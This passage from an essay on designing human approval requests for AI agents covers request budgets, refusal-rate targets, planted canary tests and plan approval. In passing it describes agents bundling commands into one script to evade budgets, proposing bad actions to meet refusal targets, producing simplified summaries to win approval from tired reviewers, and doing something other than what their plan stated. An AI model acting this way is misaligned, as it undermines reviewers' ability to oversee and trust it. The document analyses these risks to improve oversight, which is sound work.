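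These requests may also need a different form. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Amazon's Bedrock Agents has one procedure for confirming an action and another that lets the person change its details or add information before it runs. Someone choosing a hotel needs the second procedure, because answering yes or no is a poor way to express a preference.

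Designers could justify almost any request on grounds of consent or accountability, so they need some restraint. For example, nobody needs to sign off on each run of a test suite. All requests draw on the same attention, and people may answer an important one out of habit if it looks like fifty routine ones.

### Request budgets and target refusal rates

In the approval system that Huang and Zhou describe, rules first block the most dangerous actions and then allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides on the rest. The system doesn't limit how many requests the person receives. A fixed budget, such as ten requests per session, would force the software to rank actions and ask only about the most important.

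Risk varies between sessions, so a fixed budget of approval requests won't suit all of them. An agent formatting documents may have nothing worth asking about, while one updating 30 live servers may have 30 good reasons to ask. If the budget is ten requests and the agent carries on after the tenth, the remaining 20 updates go unchecked. An agent could also stay within its budget by putting many commands into one script, leaving the user with a single request that is almost impossible to judge.

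A better rule is for the agent to ask whenever the value of a request exceeds some minimum, and to treat an unusually large number of requests as a warning. The agent could then pause or group related decisions. It should not approve its own remaining actions just because the user has already answered ten questions.

Another proposal is to aim for a particular refusal rate. If users approve 97% of requests, the software might stop asking about the most routine actions until users refuse, for example, 10%. But the refusal rate depends on the reviewer as well as the requests. In the example with the 80% filter, 8% of requests concern a danger. A perfect reviewer would refuse 8%, while one who caught 17% of dangers and mistakenly refused 3% of safe actions would refuse about 4%. To reach 10%, a larger share of the requests would have to concern dangers, or people would have to refuse more safe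 actions.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of how people review are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. An agent could meet a target for how often reviewers refuse by proposing more bad actions. If developers instead train the agent to win approval, it may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired people accept.

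Refusal rates are more useful for finding problems. If users have approved one type of request thousands of times and never refused it, designers should check whether it ever involves danger. If it doesn't, and nobody needs it for consent or accountability, they can remove it. Repeated approval doesn't necessarily mean that users want a permanent rule.

A refusal can also prevent later requests if the software records what the user meant. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and rejecting a whole approach. A user who doesn't want an agent to change a database at all should not have to refuse five different ways of changing it.

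### Planted test requests

A company could measure its users' catch rate by occasionally planting a dangerous request, as Anthropic did in its test. Mitchell and colleagues call such tests canaries and suggest that a missed one could trigger a break, a change of reviewer or more training.

Results for any one person would be very imprecise. If someone caught 17 of 100 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate would run from about 11% to 26%. At one test per session, that would take 100 sessions. The method is therefore better suited to comparing large groups, such as groups of users shown different request designs, than to judging individuals.

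Tests might also keep people alert by making dangers less rare. If one in 200 real requests is dangerous, adding ten planted bad requests would raise the share of bad requests from 0.5% to 5.2%. But research on visual search gives little reason to expect a large benefit. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce misses of rare targets. Only one worked, which was to insert bursts of trials where targets were common and people were told whether they had answered correctly. It also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

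Planted requests take up time and may teach people to recognise the tests instead of the dangers. Users who discover that some requests are fake might take real ones less seriously. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at work, this monitoring is also surveillance that an employer could use to judge performance. A company could avoid some of these problems by explaining the tests and reporting only group results.

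### Approving whole plans

An agent could instead present its whole plan and ask for approval once. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that people have more to say about plans. Wang and colleagues recommend finding unclear points before work begins, when the user is still thinking about the task and a question is less disruptive.

Early checks can also save work. Zhou and colleagues built a model for deciding when an agent should pause for review, based on how likely each step is to succeed and how long it takes to check the work, find a mistake and redo the steps that follow it. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time. They tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents as they shopped, edited images and played a cooking game.

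Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the intermediate checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but lengthened them by 4.5% when it made the mistake late. Participants also spent 38% less time on each check because they had fewer steps to examine.

This supports checking work early, but it provides little evidence about catching rare dangers. The simulated agents made a mistake in six of each person's seven trials, and the model assumes that users recognise a wrong result. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

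A plan also describes only what the agent expects to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's later actions. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was that an agent carried out a different action from the one it listed. One agent reported choosing July 4 as the start of a trip, but the screen showed July 9.

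Plan approval can replace many questions about how to do the work, and it works best when the software enforces what the user approved. A plan to delete temporary files could give the agent access to one folder only, and the agent would need to make a new request to go further. If the plan includes an irreversible step, such as sending a payment, the user should still see the exact amount and recipient just before it happens, because those details may not have existed when the user approved the plan.

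### Why there is no universal number per hour

The best number of requests depends on how quickly the catch rate falls as requests increase, which nobody has measured reliably. In the invented example below, an agent again takes 200 actions, one of them dangerous. The more requests it makes, the more likely it is that one of them covers the dangerous action. The example compares two sets of catch rates, both between 5% and 17%. The rate falls quickly in one set and slowly in the other.

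| Requests | Chance the list includes the danger | Catch rate, quick decline | Danger stopped | Catch rate, slow decline | Danger stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 17% | 7.7% | 17% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 15% | 9.0% | 17% | 10.2% |
| 20 | 75% | 11% | 8.3% | 17% | 12.8% |
| 50 | 90% | 7% | 6.3% | 15% | 13.5% |
| 200 | 100% | 5% | 5.0% | 8% | 8.0% |

Of the options shown, 10 requests work best if attention declines quickly, and 50 if it declines slowly. We don't yet have enough evidence to know which is closer to the truth. Even measuring the decline precisely would not be enough to determine the best number, because a better filter would cover most of the dangers with fewer requests.

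Requests per hour is also a poor measure, because one agent may take 20 actions in an hour and another 2,000, and one person may supervise several agents at once. Ten requests that arrive while the user is waiting for a result are less disruptive than ten spread across an hour of concentrated work. Hossain and colleagues found that requests that show more information take longer to judge.

A useful experiment would randomly assign people to receive different numbers of requests over several days of their own work, and separately vary how many of those requests involved a danger. The researchers would plant requests to measure the catch rate, and would also count mistaken refusals and the time lost. They would need to repeat the experiment with experts and beginners, and with requests that show different amounts of information. A company could use the results to set a sensible limit on requests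 for its own users and tasks, but it would have to measure again whenever it changed the agent or the filter.
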